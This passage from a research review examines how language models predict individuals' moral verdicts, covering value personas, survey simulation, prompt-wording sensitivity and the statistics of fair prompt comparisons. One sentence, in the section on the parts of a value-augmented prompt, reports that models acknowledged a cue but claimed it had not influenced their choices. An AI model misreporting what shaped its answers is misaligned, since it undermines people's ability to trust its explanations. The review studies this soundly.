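The same issue arises on a larger scale when models use personas to simulate survey responses. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, family and similar subjects. They built a persona for each real respondent by turning that person's answers to a small set of questions about values into short descriptions, one per answer. A model then answered other survey questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged its answers over many personas from the same country.

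The experiment covered twelve models and ten countries, and error was the gap between the predicted and actual national averages. In most combinations of model and country, value-based personas gave a smaller error than demographic personas, naming the country, or asking for a typical person's answer. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana.

Descriptions in words also worked much better than listing a respondent's survey answers as examples. But Sorensen and colleagues found that past ratings predicted better than a profile. This may be because their predictor was trained to use such ratings, while the models Abels and colleagues used had only the prompt.

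The simulated answers varied much less than the real ones, even with a different persona each time. Comparing only the averages can hide this. Suppose people in a country rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, and half answer 1 and half answer 10. A model that divides its answers equally between 5 and 6 would match the average of 5.5 but predict no individual's answer correctly.

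Abels and colleagues corrected the spread afterwards. A model gives each possible answer k, with value r on the scale, a probability p. They replaced it with a new probability q:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Raising T flattens the distribution, which usually also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The second factor offsets this pull, with β chosen to keep the average unchanged. The corrected answers varied about as much as people's. But the correction adds no information about which people belong at which end of the scale, and Abels and colleagues point out that better national averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

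### Predicting how a person reads a text

People also differ in which values they see in a text, as the low agreement in *Whose Values?* showed. Ben may see a broken promise in Joan's story where Anna sees only kindness. Predicting these readings could help a model predict their verdicts.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried to predict which values a person would see in a comment from that person's other annotations of it. Five people labelled the sentiment, emotions, argument and topic of 50 comments by Dutch citizens about energy policy, as well as the values each comment expressed. Their agreement about the values was hardly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement).

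Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters then predicted the values that each person had marked. With no information about the person, its average F1 was 0.22. When the prompt included the person's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for ten comments, F1 improved for all five people and averaged 0.35. Including only one of the four kinds of label did not consistently improve F1.

Some of this improvement may come from information about the comment rather than about the person. The ten comments included the one under test, so the model also received an annotator's summary of its argument and topic, which could help it predict anyone's reading of that comment. To check, a researcher could give the model Anna's labels and have it predict Ben's values. If it did just as well as with Ben's own labels, the improvement would not depend on information about Ben.

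With enough past annotations, a model can learn how a person labels text without a written description of that person. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) trained a classifier of moral content in tweets with an extra component for each annotator. With this component, F1 for individual annotations rose from 62.6% to 72.8%. However, the component can only learn about people whose annotations are in the training data, and nobody can read or correct it as they could a profile.

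### How well models infer a person's values

A lot of information about a person may not help if the model can't use it. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o 200 statements that a respondent to the World Values Survey had endorsed. The model then chose which of several other statements the same person would endorse. They tested it on 800 respondents, with 39 questions in each of three rounds.

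| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Everyone gets the most common answer | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

GPT-4o improved with the statements but still did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the person. The last row shows that the limitation was in the model, because a simple statistical method made much better predictions from the same statements, although it also used a large database of other people's answers. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on such data reached 73.6%.

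GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make better use of the information they are given, but selecting the right information still seems to help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted a person's answers to new questions more accurately when a learned summary replaced the full record of earlier answers. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

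Other studies that simulate individuals differ on how much personal detail helps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.8% with rich survey data about each person and 74.6% with demographics alone, while random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between simulated and real answers averaged only 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which simulations based on interviews with each person scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for those based on demographics. Those scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Interviews may be more useful than hundreds of multiple-choice answers because they let people explain what matters to them.

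A low average error can again be misleading. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models achieved a low error in predicting answers to personality questionnaires simply by staying close to the population average. A fair test of a value profile on Joan's story would therefore include separate results for people who disagree with the majority.

Conversation is another possible source of information. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from casual chats, and its estimates correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (about 0.58). In a blind comparison, 75% of participants thought the chart from the questionnaire represented them better than the model's chart. The model had particular trouble with values that had never come up in the chats.

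### Stereotypes and consent

Using a person's values can avoid the need to guess from their age, sex or origin. Such guesses can be poor. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between its annotators' demographic traits and their moral foundations. But a value profile can also produce stereotypes. A model that reads that Anna puts her family first may assume that she is religious or politically conservative, and judge Joan as it expects such a person would. The value anchors show that models readily fill in the rest of a personality from one detail.

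In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, advice matched people's values least well when they cared most about power, achievement and similar goals, even after the researchers had adapted the model to them. The researchers suspect that models' cautious, helpful defaults work against those values. A value-based prediction of such a person's verdict might therefore be kinder than the actual verdict, although the study did not test predictions.

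People may also not want anyone to have a profile of their values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles, or at least edit the ones a model has inferred. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider value profiles sensitive personal data and would require informed consent that people can withdraw. They also warn that anyone who knows a person's values could use them to persuade that person, and suggest telling users when a system has tailored its content to their values.

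## How wording and answer format change the verdict

The verdict on Joan's lie could change with the length of a value-augmented prompt, the order of its steps, the role it assigns or its answer format, even if the listed values stay the same. Researchers measure this with a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after an edit that should not matter. A flip can correct an error or cause one, but when flips are common, it is hard to attribute a gain of a few points to the values.

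### Edits to the story

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much a model's verdict depends on the way a story is told. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", the forum behind Scruples, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each. Four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions, choosing from the forum's five verdicts or close equivalents. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

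Some edits were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others rewrote the post as a first-person dilemma without forum slang, or as a third-person story about "the main person". A third group added a persuasive sentence, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

| Verdicts that changed (%) | Surface edits | First- and third-person rewrites | Persuasive sentences | Noise floor |
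|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

The last column is needed because a model's answers are partly random, so some verdicts would change even without any edits to the text. The noise floor is the rate at which this happens, measured here as the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, less than the average floor of 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of these flips to noise.

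That comparison is too lenient, because three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one new run is to differ from the usual verdict. Suppose a model calls Joan's lie acceptable in 80% of runs. Three runs will fail to agree 48% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only 26% of the time. When a model wavers between two verdicts, the comparable floor is between a third and two-thirds of the printed one, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits therefore probably flip a few verdicts in a hundred. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate is well above even the printed floor.

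The rewrites changed far more verdicts than noise could, but the reason is less clear. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person version still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version flipped 27.3%. Both versions removed the forum's language, and the researchers also changed the labels the model could choose from. On the forum, "not the asshole" means that the other party is to blame. In a printed prompt for the first-person versions, the matching label means only that the narrator is not in the wrong, which is also true when nobody is. A model could therefore switch between these labels without judging anyone differently. Of all the flips caused by edits to the story, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame.

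A persuasive sentence can be evidence, so a model may have good reason to react to it. If Joan's friends all think she was wrong, they may know something. But some reactions are surprising, as with a post by a man who questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the original question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

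Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often (54.0%), and verdicts against the other party flipped least (8.9%). The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 30.2% for no-fault verdicts, and the rates for individual verdicts are too high to match the overall flip rate of 12.4%. The general pattern is more secure. In all four models, posts whose verdicts varied across repeated runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit.

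### Changes to the instructions

The researchers also changed the instructions without changing the story. The standard prompt has the model give its verdict first and then explain it. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 unedited posts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that the model receives before the user's text, changed 22.5%, although the prompts printed in the paper also define the verdicts in slightly different words.

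On a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, prompts that asked for one of the five verdicts agreed with each other in only 67.6% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond what would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each prompt produces each verdict. A kappa of 0.55 with 67.6% agreement implies that chance agreement was about 28%. The prompts therefore agreed 39.6 percentage points more often than expected by chance, which is 55% of the maximum possible improvement of 72 points.

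Kappa can be much lower than agreement when one answer is common. If two prompts each call eight of ten stories like Joan's acceptable, they would agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38. The same agreement would give a kappa of 0.60 if each prompt called half the stories acceptable. In the check on the edited posts, two reviewers agreed on 98 of 100 texts about whether the edit had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0 because one of them had answered "yes" every time.

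Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changes to the instructions matter more than any edit to the story, but they tested the two kinds of change on samples that are not comparable. Verdicts against the other party, which are the most stable, made up 55.6% of verdicts on the full set of posts but only about a quarter of those in the smaller sample, which the researchers had balanced by verdict. Any change would therefore probably flip more verdicts in the smaller sample.

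Still, the result for explanations matters here because value-augmented prompts ask for analysis before the verdict. If the baseline prompt asks for a verdict without analysis first, many verdicts may change whether or not the analysis is about values. Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were also sensitive, with overall flip rates between 17.2% and 22.9% on the balanced sample.

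When the models received only the post, with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change may come from misclassified replies, because another model sorted them into the five verdicts. On a small sample, that model agreed with two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time.

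### Labels, positions and the word "yes"

The labels given to the options can change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, with the two possible outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the chosen outcome in 53% of dilemmas for LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters), 38% for Mistral-7B, 36% for LLaMA 3 (8 billion) and 20% for LLaMA 3.1 (70 billion). Across 16 versions of the prompt, LLaMA 3.1 made the same choice every time in 12.6% of dilemmas, and the other three models did so in at most 1.3%.

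Some of these changes are noise, since the temperature was 0.6 and Oh and Demberg do not report repeating the original prompt. For the largest model, changing only the marks between sections of the prompt altered 11% of answers, so noise alone probably accounts for no more than that. Mistral-7B's choices seem to have depended more on position than on content. Swapping the labels changed its chosen outcome in only 10% of dilemmas, but swapping the order of the two descriptions changed it in 78%.

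The answer to a yes-no question can reflect several of these preferences at once. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether Joan's lie was acceptable, the answer may reflect approval of the lie, a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations in 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas, with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The trials varied whether the question was about approving or opposing the action, the order of the options, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels. If a model's answers reflect approval of the action, it should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?".

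The largest apparent preferences for "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models looked nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but neutral labels revealed a separate bias towards one of the verdicts. Reasoning removed only some of these effects. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the preference for a position but not for a word. The biases were largest when a model was close to undecided, which fits the finding that verdicts on disputed Reddit posts change most often.

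Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. Classifiers from two model families both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and never assigned opposite choices. Classification worked much better here than for free replies to the Reddit posts, probably because Huang's models had to choose between two actions, whereas the replies about the posts had to fit one of five verdicts.

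The wording of the question can matter more than the labels. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a study that had found reasoning models more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. When the original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?" to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered "yes" 99% of the time. Most of the difference came from the 69% of replies to the original wording that were refusals or took no clear position. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini varied less, answering "yes" 86% to 100% of the time across four wordings.

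A person can think an action is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it, but Himmelreich treats the questions as equivalent. GPT-4o-mini almost never agreed that the user should push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, yet it called the push permissible in 92% of replies. That may be a reasonable distinction, although the model also answered "yes" to the lever question when Himmelreich reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". Chakraborty and colleagues also ask different questions in different prompts.

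### Evidence of stability

Some rewordings have little effect. Madur, who mainly studied reasoning mode, also tested five models on ten scenarios, each worded in two ways. With reasoning mode on or off, each model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios. Overall, the verdict changed in 6 of 100 comparisons, close to the 7.5% rate for surface edits to Reddit posts. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur's 95% intervals extend about 20 percentage points in either direction. Madur also kept the answer format the same, so the result does not conflict with the larger effects of new labels or instructions.

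More recent models can also ignore irrelevant material. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Remarks about the weather did not change the models' advice. When one message contained an argument for an action and an argument against it, their order did not change the advice either. When the two arguments came in separate messages, the models gave more weight to the later one.

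Overall, changing the order reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Each conversation was run only once, so some of these reversals may be noise. Even so, asking about Joan's values one message at a time may produce a different verdict from asking about them all at once. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a comparison of moral judgements across languages, also reports order effects that were small on average but clearer in a Mistral model.

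Verdicts also vary less with wording in clear cases. Oh and Demberg found high accuracy across versions of the prompt when one outcome killed people and the other spared them. A value-augmented prompt is most likely to help in disputed cases, where wording also has the greatest effect.

### Which parts of a value-augmented prompt could matter

The table lists the parts of a value-augmented prompt whose wording could change a verdict.

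| Part of the prompt | Closest evidence that its wording matters |
|---|---|
| Names of the values | In *ProMoral-Bench*, naming "Self-Direction" instead of "Conformity" lowered Claude's accuracy on Scruples by 6.6 points |
| Definitions | Shorter or better-chosen explanations improved value detection, but the studies did not measure verdicts |
| Order of the list | Models detecting values tended to choose from the beginning and end of a long list |
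| Role | Asking LLaMA 3.1 which outcome was better "for you", not "for autonomous driving", changed 14% of answers, compared with 11% for different section marks |
| Verdict before or after the analysis | Reversing the order changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited Reddit posts |
| The question | GPT-4o went from 14% to 99% "yes" when "should I" became "is it permissible" |

Only the first row comes from a value-augmented prompt for predicting verdicts. None of these studies scores the verdicts after changing only the order of the ten values, only their definitions or only the role in the prompt.

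The name of a value may also hint at the expected answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, short cues changed how often models chose an option by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points. The researchers compared each neutral prompt with versions that each included a cue towards one of the options, and some cues moved choices away from the option they were meant to favour. Models often identified a cue but reported that it had not affected them, so asking a model whether the list influenced its verdict would not reliably show whether it did.

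The same design could test a value-augmented prompt. For Joan's story, one version could name benevolence, which favours her brother, and another could name conformity, which favours the promise to Pete. If the verdict changes to match the named value, the model is probably using the name as a hint instead of weighing the two values.

### A fair comparison

A fair test needs a placebo prompt that matches the value-augmented one in everything except the content of its list. The placebo could list ten kinds of furniture and instruct the model to consider which ones bear on Joan's decision. Such an odd instruction might make the model's predictions worse, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real values. A second control could therefore keep the names of Schwartz's values but shuffle their definitions, so that "benevolence" is defined as status and control over others. If the real list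 does no better than the shuffled one, its definitions are not helping, though the model may still be using what it learned about the names in training.

Each prompt also needs several wordings. Earlier work on the rule-breaking vignettes found that accuracy varied by about 4.4 points around the average of four wordings. If rewording has the same effect here, the average of k wordings has a standard error of 4.4/√k, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large. With five wordings of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, which is larger than the gain researchers are looking for in most studies. Using matching paraphrases in both prompts would cancel some of this variation. For yes-no questions, *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, by Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, provides rewordings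 that use synonyms, antonyms and phrases that invite agreement more or less strongly.

The researcher should run each wording several times on each item and calculate the noise floor in the same way as the flip rate. Runs of the two prompts should alternate, because a model can change over time. In Himmelreich's study, the share of "yes" answers that the same version of GPT-4o gave to an identical prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. The researcher should also count refusals and unreadable answers separately. Otherwise, a prompt that only makes a model answer more often will seem to improve its moral judgement.

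The last requirement is a paired test, because the model answers the same items under both prompts. It gets most items right under both or wrong under both, so only the items it gets right under exactly one prompt help to tell the prompts apart. McNemar's test compares how many of these items the model gets right under each prompt. *ProMoral-Bench* uses this test for other pairs of prompts, with one answer per item.

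### A two-point gain on 582 items

Suppose a plain reasoning prompt correctly predicts 384 of UniMoral's 582 choices, and a value-augmented prompt correctly predicts 396. Accuracy rises from 66.0% to 68.0%, a gain of 2.1 points when calculated from the unrounded accuracies. If the two prompts had answered different sets of 582 items, the 95% interval for the gain would run from −3.3 to 7.5 points.

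Because they answered the same items, the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. Let b be the number of errors that the value-augmented prompt corrects and c the number of correct answers that it spoils. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The net gain is twelve items in every row below.

| Answers that changed | Corrected | Spoiled | 95% interval for the gain (points) | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the prompts are equally good |
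|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (5%) | 21 | 9 | 0.2 to 3.9 | 4% |
| 58 (10%) | 35 | 23 | −0.5 to 4.6 | 15% |
| 116 (20%) | 64 | 52 | −1.6 to 5.7 | 31% |

The gain is convincing only if the value-augmented prompt changes almost none of the other answers, which seems unlikely. On the Reddit posts, putting the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and about half of all flips caused by new instructions changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault. That suggests such a change would flip roughly 12% of two-way verdicts, which would make a gain of twelve items easy to get by chance.

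The intervals are also too narrow, because UniMoral has three items for each dilemma. If the three results for each dilemma were always identical, there would be only 194 independent cases and the margins would be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide. Even the interval in the first row would then include zero. Resampling whole dilemmas instead of single items when estimating the intervals would account for this.

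A larger test set is the surest remedy. A researcher would need about 2,000 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, if the prompts lead to different answers on 10% of items. If the answers differ on 20% of items, the researcher would need about 3,900.
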